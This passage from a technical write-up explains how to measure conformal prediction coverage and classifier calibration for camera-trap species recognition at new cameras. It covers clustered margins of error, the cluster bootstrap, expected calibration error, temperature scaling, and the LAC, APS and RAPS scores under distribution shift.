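Suppose a test set has 500 images from each of 20 cameras, with 90% coverage and a within-camera correlation of 0.1. If the images were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.3 points, and the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or ±0.6 points. But the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 10,000 images carry as much information as about 196 independent ones, and the margin is ±4.2 points. A measured coverage of 87% is therefore compatible with 90%, although it would look like clear undercoverage if the correlation were ignored.

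When average coverage is 90%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the true coverage of individual cameras has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. If coverage across cameras follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and roughly this spread, 39% of cameras have less than 90% coverage and 13% have less than 80%.

Taking more images at the same cameras hardly reduces the margin of error. Even with unlimited images from each of the 20 cameras, it would still be about ±4.2 points, because the differences between cameras remain. Spreading the same 10,000 images over 200 cameras, 50 from each, would reduce it to ±1.4 points. A team with a fixed labelling budget therefore does better to label a few images from many cameras, unless it needs precise results for each camera.

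Real data show design effects of this kind, although published examples mostly concern accuracy. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* tested four systems on 9,056 images from Nkhotakota in Malawi and computed confidence intervals that allow for differences between sites. Accuracy was 89.7% (88.0% to 91.1%) for its own classifier, DeepFaune-SSA, and 34.2% (30.3% to 38.1%) for SpeciesNet. These intervals are much wider than they would be if the images were independent, and their widths imply design effects of about 6 and 16. The SpeciesNet interval is as wide as one from roughly 570 independent images. The design effect can thus differ greatly between classifiers on the same images, so a value of ρ from one study is only a rough guide for the next.

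Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions often concern one passage. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which for camera traps means the number of locations next to the number of images.

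Pooled coverage has a larger margin of error when some cameras have many more images than others. When ρ is not tiny, K unequal cameras give roughly the same precision as (m₁ + … + m_K)² / (m₁² + … + m_K²) equal ones. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* lists 32 cameras with between 1,763 and 15,134 images each, which by this formula are equivalent to about 23 equal cameras. The ten cameras in the earlier example are equivalent to 1.4, because one camera almost entirely determines their pooled coverage.

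The right margin of error depends on which places the coverage estimate is meant to describe. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to adjust depends essentially on how the researcher sampled the data or assigned a treatment. If a reserve has exactly 20 cameras and labels a random sample of their images to estimate coverage on its own archive, differences between cameras are not a source of error, and the margin is about ±0.6 points. If the 20 cameras stand for all the places where a camera might go, the margin is ±4.2 points. An estimate for new regions has to treat each region as one unit, so three held-out regions are a sample of three, regardless of how many cameras they contain.

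### Resampling whole cameras

The design effect formula assumes cameras of equal size and needs a value for ρ. The cluster bootstrap avoids both by imitating the choice of cameras on a computer:

1. Fix the classifier and the threshold. For each of the K test cameras, record the number of images and the number whose prediction set contains the true label.
2. Draw K cameras at random with replacement. A camera drawn twice counts twice, with all its images, and some cameras will be missing.
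3. Compute the coverage measure of interest from this draw, whether pooled, averaged over cameras or the share of cameras at the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

The classifier runs only once, so even 10,000 repetitions take little time. The threshold stays fixed, so the interval applies only to that threshold. Accounting for variation in the choice of calibration cameras would also require resampling those cameras and recomputing the threshold each time.

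Step 2 must draw cameras, not images or bursts. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* resampled whole sites where it could, but its Namibian dataset has no site identifiers, so it resampled image sequences there. The resulting interval implies a design effect of only about 1.6. Resampling sequences treats two sequences from the same camera as independent, so it would probably have given a narrow interval whether or not the Namibian sites are more alike than those in Malawi.

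The bootstrap can be unreliable with few cameras. In the example with one large camera and nine small ones, about 35% of the draws miss the large camera and give a pooled coverage of 75%, while all the others give 92.5% or more. The 95% interval runs from 75% to 95%, but no draws fall between 75% and 92.5%. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, pass on the advice to look at the whole bootstrap distribution, because one with several peaks is probably a poor approximation. They also suggest leaving out one cluster at a time. Here, leaving out the large camera moves pooled coverage from 92.5% to 75%, which shows that the result depends on a single location.

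MacKinnon and colleagues write that there is "no magic number" for how many clusters (here, cameras) are enough. They report that the standard formulas that allow for clustering are fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 or more in bad ones. The worst cases have one dominant cluster. In one simulation, half of the data belonged to one of 201 clusters, and tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time. Very small clusters do little harm to a pooled figure if there are enough large ones, but they do more harm to an average over cameras, where a camera with three images counts as much as any other.

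The bootstrap does not solve these problems. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations show that resampling clusters can produce far too many false alarms or far too few. For a simple average over about 20 cameras with similar numbers of images, a sensible check is to compute the standard error by hand and multiply it by 2.09, the value from the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. In the earlier example, this widens the margin from ±4.2 to ±4.5 points. A bootstrap interval much narrower than this is probably wrong.

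*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on the normal distribution fail on small grouped tests, even after the usual correction for grouping. It instead proposes a Bayesian model in which each group's success rate is drawn from a Beta distribution, so the number of successes in the group is Beta-Binomial. For camera traps, such a model would estimate both the average coverage and its spread across cameras. But with ten cameras, the estimated spread would depend heavily on the assumptions made before seeing the data.

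Estimating the share of cameras that reach the target coverage takes the most cameras. If every test camera reaches 90%, every bootstrap draw gives a share of 100% and the interval has zero width. An exact binomial calculation reflects the uncertainty better. If one in ten locations fell short of the target, 29 randomly chosen cameras would all reach it with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Showing with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten locations reach the target therefore takes 29 cameras with no failures. A result of one success among ten cameras, as in the example, is compatible with a true share anywhere between 0.3% and 45%.

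### Why repeated random splits give too small an error

Many experiments repeat a random split and report the average and standard deviation of the results. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this as a check on the software. The tester pools the labelled images, divides them at random into calibration and validation images, computes coverage, and repeats this many times. If the average coverage isn't close to the target, there is probably a mistake in the code.

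This check cannot measure differences between cameras, because each split puts images from every camera on both sides. The calibration images therefore always include the hard cameras in about the right proportion. With 20 cameras of 1,000 images each, split into halves, coverage would vary by only about 0.4 points from one split to the next. Setting the threshold on 20 cameras with 500 images each and testing it on 20 others of the same size would instead give a standard deviation of about 3 points, assuming the same within-camera correlation of 0.1. Repeating the random split a thousand times makes the average very precise, but only for cameras that supplied calibration images.

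Splitting by camera is better, but the repetitions still reuse the same cameras. In their iWildCam experiment, Wang and Goel ran 30 trials, each with 20 training cameras and 20 new test cameras. They show the full distribution of coverage over the trials, which is more informative than an average because it shows how often a method fails badly. But iWildCam has only 48 new test cameras, so two trials share about eight of them on average. Dividing the standard deviation by √30, as if the trials were independent, would therefore understate the uncertainty in the average. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* has a similar overlap, since it repeated its species experiment 20 times with 169 test cameras each, producing 3,380 camera results from the same 219 cameras.

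Averaging over repetitions is still useful because it makes the result depend less on any one split. To estimate the margin of error, one can average each camera's results over all trials in which it was a test camera, then resample the cameras. This treats the number of distinct cameras as the sample size, but it misses some of the dependence that arises because cameras tested in some trials are used to set the thresholds in others.

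### Comparing set sizes

Small sets save reviewers time, but any method can produce small sets by leaving out the correct label more often. If one method covers 84% of images with 2.1 labels on average and another covers 90% with 3.0, the sizes alone do not show which is better. A fair comparison adjusts each method's target until both achieve the same coverage on the same test images, then compares the sizes. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* does this when it compares methods with different guarantees. For every α, it uses the largest δ at which its method covers a larger share of all test images than the competing method. Because its method then covers slightly more images, its sets are also slightly larger.

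Matching the methods' coverage requires test labels, which a project at a new site doesn't have. The comparison therefore shows how efficient the sets are, but not whether a method would have reached its target coverage without those labels. A report should give coverage and set size at the nominal target, as well as set size after matching. The methods must also be compared on the same kind of coverage, because two methods with equal pooled coverage can differ widely in how many cameras reach the target.

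For many methods, comparing set sizes at equal coverage is uninformative. If two methods use the same score and apply a single threshold to all images, equal coverage means the same threshold, apart from ties, and therefore the same sets. Any difference in their set sizes at the nominal target comes from a difference in coverage, so the only useful comparison is how close each method's coverage is to the target. Comparing sizes at equal coverage can be informative when the methods use different scores, different classifiers, or thresholds that vary between images or cameras.

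A threshold computed from labelled images at the new site is a useful reference because it shows how large the sets have to be there, given the classifier and the score. If sets average 2 labels at familiar cameras and a correction method raises this to 5 at new ones, but the reference threshold also gives sets averaging 4.8 labels at 90% coverage, nearly all of the increase is due to the difficulty of the site. With the same score and a single threshold, a method whose sets are clearly smaller than the reference sets must cover fewer images. The images used to set the reference threshold should come from different bursts than the images used to test it, or the reference will look slightly better than it is.

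The mean set size can also hide differences in what reviewers would experience. With iWildCam's 182 labels, a method that returns one label for 95% of images and all 182 for the rest has a mean set size of about 10, as does a method that returns ten labels for every image. Most reviewers would strongly prefer the first, which leaves them with one image in twenty to identify from scratch. Reporting the median, the share of sets with exactly one label, the share of empty sets and the share of sets too large to be useful would reveal the difference.

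Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting a histogram of set sizes and generally prefer a wide spread, because a good method should return small sets for easy images and large ones for hard images. The histogram doesn't show whether the hard images get the large sets, so Angelopoulos and Bates also group the images by set size, for example into one label, two labels and more than two, and compute coverage in each group. If sets with one label cover only 80% of their images while sets with more than two cover 99%, the method produces sets that are too small for the images reviewers are most likely to skip.

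They also suggest reporting the lowest coverage in any group, which could be a camera. This minimum is misleading when cameras have few images. If 48 cameras each had 100 independent images and a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage would typically be about 83% by chance. Comparing the measured minimum with the minimum expected from chance alone avoids mistaking sampling error for a fault in the method.

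When two methods run on the same cameras, the difference between them is often much more certain than either result. A hard camera tends to lower the coverage of both, and this common effect cancels in the difference. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of the difference:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r),

where r is the correlation between the two results. If both have a standard error of 2.1 points and r is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.0 if the methods had run on separate sets of cameras. In the bootstrap, it is enough to use the same draw of cameras for both methods and record the difference each time. This works for set sizes too, but the coverage has to be matched again in every draw, since two methods that cover equally many images at one selection of cameras may not do so at another.

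## Checking whether the classifier's probabilities can be trusted

Under exchangeability, split conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the simpler rule of adding labels until their probabilities sum to 90% does need them. Anyone who uses that rule, or who reads a probability of 0.9 as nine chances in ten, needs to know how well the probabilities match observed frequencies, and whether they still match at a new camera.

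### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The usual check uses only the top label for each image, and the probability the classifier gives that label is called its confidence. The tester sorts labelled test images into bins by confidence, then computes the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good probability calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

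Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of images in bin m and N is the total. Here is an example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
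| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.7 points, usually written as 10.7%. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) also defines an average calibration error, which weights all bins equally and would be 9 points here, and a maximum calibration error, which would be 12 points. It abbreviates average calibration error to ACE, but *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* uses ACE for adaptive calibration error, which adapts the bins to the data.

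High confidence alone does not show that a classifier is well calibrated. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* ran its model on all 48,165 labelled instances in its own dataset and found a mean confidence of 0.95 to 0.99 for every class. It also warns that a detector can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Calibration error can't be calculated from these figures without the matching accuracy. Even with it, the result would not show how well calibrated the model is at new locations, because the images came from the model's own training distribution.

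### Errors that the average hides

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a classifier has 75% confidence for half of the images and 95% for the other half, but is right for 85% of the images in each half. A single bin from 2/3 to 1 has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 85%, so the gap is zero. Narrower bins that separate the two halves would show that the classifier is underconfident by 10 points in the first half and overconfident by 10 points in the second.

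Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance creates gaps even where the classifier's probabilities are accurate. In a bin of 13 images with a true accuracy of 80%, measured accuracy typically differs from 80% by about 9 points. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same bins and similar numbers of images.

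The Brier score doesn't use bins. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the true label and 0 for all others. If the half-hidden animal from the earlier example is a white-tailed deer, the image's score is 0.54² + 0.31² + 0.14² + 0.06² + 0.03² = 0.41. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report the Brier score alongside ECE because it covers all labels and also reflects the classifier's accuracy. Its dependence on accuracy makes it harder to interpret as a measure of calibration alone.

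When a classifier predicts one species far more often than the rest, a small overall gap between confidence and accuracy can hide errors on the other species. Suppose it labels 1,000 images with a confidence of about 0.95, 900 as deer and 100 as other species. If 891 of the deer labels and 59 of the others are correct, overall accuracy is 95% and the gap is about zero, even though only 59% of the non-deer labels are correct.

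Classwise ECE, which is the average of the ECEs computed for each label, doesn't solve this when the label list is long. For one network on iWildCam, *Target-Agnostic Calibration* reports an ordinary ECE of 15.0% and a classwise ECE of 0.196%. The classwise figure is tiny because most of the 182 labels are absent from almost every image and are correctly given a probability near zero. A reliability diagram for the predictions of each important species is more useful.

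Pooling cameras can hide errors too. Suppose two cameras supply equal numbers of images, and the classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every image but is right on 70% of them at one camera and 90% at the other. Pooled accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero, although the probabilities are off by 10 percentage points at each camera. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) found that calibration on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, looked good on the pooled data but was much worse for individual types of corruption. They propose computing ECE separately for each domain (here, each camera) and averaging the results.

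For camera traps, this average can be too high because the median iWildCam camera has only 194 images. With 15 bins, that is about 13 images per bin, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a sizeable ECE at many cameras. Yu and colleagues dropped domains with fewer than 300 images from one of their datasets. A simpler measure for cameras with few images is mean confidence minus accuracy, which requires no bins. It can miss errors that cancel within a camera, but it has less upward bias from small samples, and its sign shows whether the classifier is over- or underconfident.

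### Temperature scaling

The most common repair, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's raw outputs, or logits, by one number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zₖ is the logit of label k. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and lowers the confidence. A T below 1 raises it. The tester usually chooses the T that gives the true labels of held-out images the highest likelihood. With T = 2, the probability of white-tailed deer in the earlier example falls from 0.46 to 0.33, while that of coyote rises from 0.03 to 0.09. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

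A single temperature T cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident at one camera and underconfident at another, because any T that improves the probabilities at one camera makes them worse at the other. Fitting T on pooled images from both cameras may give a value near 1, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

*SatoyamaCT* reports mixed results from temperature scaling on held-out regions. For a simple classifier on features from BioCLIP, a vision model for biology, scaling reduced ECE from 4.7% to 2.1% in Mie and from 6.9% to 3.1% in Shizuoka, but raised it from 8.8% to 14.7% in Wakayama. One explanation that fits these figures is that the fitted temperature raised the classifier's confidence. That would reduce ECE in the two easier regions but increase it in Wakayama, where only 59% of the top labels were right.

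Yu and colleagues let the temperature vary between images. They fit one temperature for each known domain, then use linear regression to predict the temperature of a new image from the network's features. On microscope images of cells from 14 new experiments, the average ECE per experiment was 26.2% for a standard network, 13.8% with one shared temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. The method needs labelled images from several domains and should work best at sites that resemble some of them. Yu and colleagues did not test it on camera traps.

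### A study of European camera traps

*Beyond accuracy*, a 2023 preprint by Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues, is the most detailed study of probability calibration for camera traps. It was published in *Remote Sensing in Ecology and Conservation* in 2025 as *Being confident in confidence scores*. The images came from DeepFaune, a collaboration of more than 50 partners, mostly in France. MegaDetector found the animals, and the classifiers received only the 429,347 crops, which covered 22 classes. For each species, the validation images came from different partners than the training images, so a network could not do well by recognising backgrounds.

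The three test sets came from separate field programmes:

| Test set | Images | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Orlu reserve, French Pyrenees | 100,266 | 12 |
| Écrins National Park, French Alps | 8,106 | 12 |
| Peneda-Gerês National Park, Portugal | 99,750 | 16 |

The cameras were therefore very probably new to the networks, although the preprint describes no camera-by-camera check for overlap. The animals were less new, since two of the areas are in France and the third is also in western Europe. The results give little evidence about how the networks would do on another continent.

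Dussert and colleagues trained five networks and computed expected calibration error (ECE) with 20 bins. More accurate networks were generally better calibrated. On the Portuguese images, ECE was 2.37% for ConvNext, 5.04% for Swin Transformer V2, and 34.27% for MobileNetV3, a small network that can run inside a camera. Calibration thus depended on the choice of network far more than one would expect from the common advice to train any network and correct its probabilities afterwards.

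The best temperature was usually above 1, so the networks were mostly overconfident. For the more accurate networks, it was also similar across the three areas. Using one shared temperature per network reduced ECE by 38% on average compared with no scaling. However, Dussert and colleagues chose this temperature to minimise average ECE on the same three labelled test sets, so 38% is a somewhat optimistic estimate of the reduction in a fourth area. A fairer test would be to choose the temperature on two areas and measure ECE on the third. The *Data release of Being confident in confidence scores* (2023) includes the networks' precomputed features for all three test sets, so anyone could run this test.

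### Combining the images of a burst

Ecologists usually want one answer per burst. Dussert and colleagues grouped consecutive images from one camera if they were at most 10 seconds apart, which gave sequences of 1 to 213 images. They compared four ways of combining the predictions:

- **Average score:** average the probabilities of each label over the images.
- **Average logit:** average the logits of each label, then apply the softmax.
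- **Max score:** keep the probabilities of the image with the highest single probability.
- **Max logit:** keep the probabilities of the image with the highest single logit.

Suppose a burst has two images and the only possible labels are deer and boar. The classifier gives deer a probability of 0.99 in the first image and 0.60 in the second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.795, and keeping the maximum gives 0.99. Averaging the logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, 99 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which gives about 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. The maximum logit could come from either image, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

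Combining images made the networks more accurate, by up to 10 percentage points for MobileNetV3 in Portugal. Averaging scores and averaging logits improved accuracy most, but the two methods differed greatly in calibration. Averaged scores were underconfident and had the highest ECE of the four methods. Errors in single images partly cancel over a burst, which raises accuracy but not the average probability. Maximum scores were overconfident, as expected from a method that always uses the most confident image.

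Averaged logits had the lowest ECE in the analysis with temperature scaling, at 1.17% on average. They were nearly calibrated even without scaling, which Dussert and colleagues attribute to two offsetting errors: the networks are overconfident on single images, and averaging moves the result towards underconfidence. If a network is already well calibrated on single images, averaging could therefore make it underconfident. A project that reports one answer per burst should fit the temperature and measure ECE on whole bursts. Similarly, a prediction-set threshold chosen on single images does not carry over to combined predictions.

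### Measurements at unseen cameras

Research on calibration under distribution shift predates the camera-trap studies. According to Yu and colleagues, Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that networks were much less well calibrated after a shift. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), Wald and colleagues tested whether good calibration in every training domain also helps accuracy in new ones, and found gains on several *WILDS* datasets, including one with images from an unseen hospital. In an early result for iWildCam, the method in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) lowered ECE on the new cameras by 0.9 points compared with temperature scaling.

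*Target-Agnostic Calibration* has more recent and more complete results for iWildCam. It fine-tuned the same type of network, a ResNet-50, with different training methods and measured ECE on the shifted test set:

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the standard loss | 77.5% | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Label smoothing | 77.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
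| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 75.9% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Focal loss | 74.0% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| AugMix, which adds altered copies of images | 49.1% | 22.2% | 3.4% |

The standard network was badly calibrated at first, but scaling with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error. ECE does not measure how informative a classifier is, so AugMix (last row) could have the lowest ECE in this table after scaling even though it misclassified half of the images.

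A network trained with the same paper's own method had an ECE of 8.2% on the validation images and 2.6% on the test images. The validation accuracy of 63.6% is close to what the standard *WILDS* network reached on the 32 new validation cameras, so the validation images probably come from those cameras. If so, the network's calibration error differed by a factor of about three between two groups of cameras that were both new to it. All these figures pool many cameras, so errors at single cameras could be larger.

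Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on eight image tasks, including iWildCam with both groups of new cameras. Networks that started from large pretrained vision models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. For single networks, it worked well to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for temperature scaling. They added about a tenth as many textures as ordinary images and assigned equal probability to every label for them. This raises the fitted temperature, which lowers the classifier's confidence on all images. It often improved calibration after a shift, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on familiar data. Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped, but adding textures was often harmful when predictions were averaged.

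Shifts more severe than those between cameras can make calibration much worse. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE above 55% for networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Its correction often brought ECE below 15%, which is still about as high as the standard network's ECE on iWildCam without correction.

Nobody seems to have published an ECE for SpeciesNet or BioCLIP 2 at unseen cameras. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* does report BioCLIP 2's accuracy without any training on the site's images. Averaged over species, accuracy was above 90% at 161 of 546 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The probabilities can be right at all of these cameras only if confidence falls wherever accuracy does, and the Wakayama results give reason to doubt that it does so reliably.

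### What prediction sets need from the probabilities

ECE is a poor guide to the size of conformal prediction sets because the ranking of labels within each image matters most for set size. If the true label is nearly always among the classifier's top two, small sets can reach 90% coverage even if the probabilities are far off, but if it is often ranked twentieth, the sets have to be large however well calibrated the top label is.

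Temperature scaling can also change how labels from different images rank against each other, which matters because one threshold applies to all images. Suppose one image has two labels at 0.5 each, and another has one label at 0.6 and four at 0.1. Scaling with T = 2 leaves the two labels at 0.5 but lowers the 0.6 to 0.38. If the threshold is gradually lowered, it now admits both 0.5 labels before the label that started at 0.6. Scaling can therefore make conformal sets somewhat larger or smaller, and the project has to recompute the threshold afterwards.

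The rule of adding labels until their probabilities sum to 90% is much more sensitive to T. For the half-hidden deer, it returns three labels with the original probabilities, two with T = 0.5 and four with T = 2, although the ranking never changes. A low ECE doesn't show which of these sets is right, because ECE measures only the top label's probability and the rule also uses the others. A more direct test compares the total probability of the labels in each set with how often the sets contain the true label. Later measurements of coverage do essentially this.

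Neither approach can correct a confident mistake by changing the temperature. In Wakayama, the *SatoyamaCT* classifier labelled some Japanese hares as sika deer with a probability of 0.97 to 0.99, which leaves at most 0.03 for hare. With the earlier cut-off of 0.12, the prediction set would contain only deer. If an actual deer image has the same logits, it gets the same set at every temperature, so adding hare to the misclassified image's set also adds it to the deer image's set.

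## Building prediction sets and measuring the coverage lost at new cameras

Split conformal prediction works with any score, and the choice of score determines how many labels the prediction sets contain for easy and hard images. Most work on image classifiers uses one of three scores. All three rank an image's labels from most to least probable, but they differ in how far down that ranking the prediction set extends.

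### Three scores for one image

Let p(y) be the probability of label y, r(y) its rank (1 for the most probable label) and A(y) the total probability of all labels ranked above it. The scores are:

- LAC: 1 − p(y)
- APS: A(y) + u · p(y)
- RAPS: A(y) + u · p(y) + λ · max(0, r(y) − k)

LAC, short for least ambiguous classifier, is the one-minus-probability score from the earlier examples. Some papers call it THR, for threshold. APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. RAPS, the regularised version, adds a penalty of λ for every rank beyond k. For the half-hidden animal from the first example, with u = 1, λ = 0.1 and k = 2, the scores are:

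| Label | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-tailed deer | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mule deer | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Elk | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Moose | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Coyote | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The scores have different scales, so each needs its own threshold, computed from the calibration images. If the thresholds are 0.88 for LAC, 0.95 for APS and 0.98 for RAPS, then LAC and APS both return the two deer and elk, while RAPS returns only the two deer. The RAPS penalty matters more with 182 labels, where APS may have to include dozens of very unlikely species to reach its threshold.

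### Random sets and empty sets

Without the random number (u fixed at 1), APS can produce an empty set when the classifier gives one label a very high probability. In the sharp daytime picture, the easiest image, coyote has a probability of 0.97 and therefore an APS score of 0.97. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so the set is empty.

The probabilities for the half-hidden animal can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with white-tailed deer from 0 to 0.46, mule deer from 0.46 to 0.77, and so on. The random u makes the true label's score a random point in that label's segment. If the classifier's probabilities are right, each species is the true one with a probability equal to the length of its segment, so the score is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. It has a 90% chance of falling below 0.9, whether the image is blurred or sharp. With perfect probabilities, APS would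 therefore need a threshold of 0.9 for 90% coverage, and would cover easy and hard images equally well.

At that threshold, the set for the half-hidden animal always contains both deer. It contains elk if 0.77 + 0.14u ≤ 0.90, which happens 93% of the time. The coyote picture still gets an empty set about 7% of the time. Running the program twice on one image can give two different sets, which a reviewer may find hard to accept. A project can avoid empty sets by always keeping the top label. This can only raise coverage, but it makes the sets slightly larger on average.

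LAC leaves sets empty for the opposite kind of image, like the half-hidden animal under the stricter threshold in the first example. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) tested one network that was about 99% accurate on a simple ten-label task. With a 95% coverage target, its LAC sets contained 0.95 labels on average, so at least one in twenty was empty.

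### Why LAC usually gives the smallest sets

Adding a label to a set increases the total size by one and, if the probabilities are right, increases the expected number of sets that contain the true label by that label's probability. LAC therefore reaches a given coverage with the fewest labels, because it takes the most probable labels first, across all images, and stops at a common cut-off. Any other rule would include a label with a probability of, say, 0.05 in one image while leaving out one with 0.20 in another, and swapping the two would raise coverage without adding a label.

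Models' probabilities are imperfect, but the result mostly holds in practice. Fillioux and colleagues tested 17 large pretrained vision models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, with a 90% target. LAC gave the smallest sets on average for every model, followed by RAPS. However, LAC's smaller sets come with uneven coverage across labels. With CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, LAC covered only 43% of the images of its worst-covered label, compared with 56% for APS.

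The size of APS sets depends heavily on the many tiny probabilities of the lowest-ranked labels. Two networks in the same study had nearly equal accuracy, about 76%, and their LAC sets both averaged 2.4 labels, but their APS sets averaged 9.4 and 38.8. Temperature scaling makes APS sets larger when it moves probability to the lowest-ranked labels. For DINOv2-B, a mid-sized version of the DINOv2 network, scaling with T = 1.1 improved the calibration of the top label and left LAC sets at 1.4 labels, but increased APS sets from 7.5 to 10.5.

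### How the scores behave after a shift

Fillioux and colleagues also set thresholds on ImageNet and applied them to shifted versions of it. These are the results for CLIP:

| Test images | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 90.0%, 3.0 labels | 90.1%, 9.5 labels | 90.0%, 3.7 labels |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 87.7%, 2.9 labels | 86.4%, 6.8 labels | 88.2%, 3.6 labels |
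| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 89.3%, 3.4 labels | 93.0%, 11.9 labels | 89.0%, 4.1 labels |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be difficult | 64.8%, 6.8 labels | 91.2%, 39.4 labels | 62.4%, 6.5 labels |

APS kept its coverage on the hardest images by returning about 39 labels per image. When a classifier becomes less certain, its probability spreads over more labels, and APS has to include more of them to reach the same sum. LAC sets can shrink instead. With a cut-off of 0.12, a LAC set can never have more than eight labels, because nine would need a total probability above one. If the classifier spreads its probability evenly over 20 species, each has 0.05 and the LAC set is empty, while APS with a threshold of 0.9 returns about 18 labels. RAPS limits the growth of APS sets by adding a penalty to the scores of lower-ranked labels. In the study, the penalty for a label in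 twelfth place is 1.0, which equals the sum of all the probabilities.

These results do not show that APS is the better score after a shift. LAC would also have covered more images with sets of 39 labels, and the study does not compare the scores at equal coverage. On ImageNet-V2, APS was the worst of the three. APS sets grow when the classifier is less confident, so APS would not help with the Japanese hares that the classifier in Wakayama confidently labelled as deer.

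The study's description leaves unclear whether the last layer of each classifier learned from ImageNet or from the shifted images. If it learned from the shifted images, the losses would be smaller than for a classifier that had never seen such images. An earlier experiment did find much larger losses. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, used ordinary ImageNet classifiers and set the thresholds on half of the ImageNet validation images. On ImageNet-R, the results were:

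| Classifier | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.4%, 3.4 labels | 71.0%, 26.6 labels | 48.9%, 3.5 labels |
| ViT-B, a larger transformer network | 58.1%, 0.95 labels | 83.6%, 27.5 labels | 67.9%, 3.2 labels |

ViT-B's LAC sets were smaller on the new images than on ordinary ImageNet images, where they averaged 1.2 labels. A user who looked only at set size would have thought the new images were easier.

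Motion blur, which is common in night-time camera-trap images, had a similar effect. Coverage with ViT-B and LAC fell from 85% at the mildest of five blur levels to 54% at the most severe. Averaged over the five levels, APS sets had 27 labels and 89% coverage, while LAC sets had 1.2 labels and 72% coverage. Kasa and Taylor found that more accurate classifiers generally kept more of their coverage after a shift. Their networks are old and they did not test shifts between cameras, so we can learn little from the percentages about a modern species classifier.

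### Uncorrected coverage on iWildCam

Two papers measured coverage on iWildCam when a LAC threshold with a 90% coverage target is applied to new cameras without correction. Kasa and colleagues found 84% coverage with 3.9 labels per set. An appendix gives 83% and 3.5 labels for the same baseline, so the coverage figure is stable only to about one percentage point. Correia and Louizos found 79.6% coverage with 24.4 labels per set.

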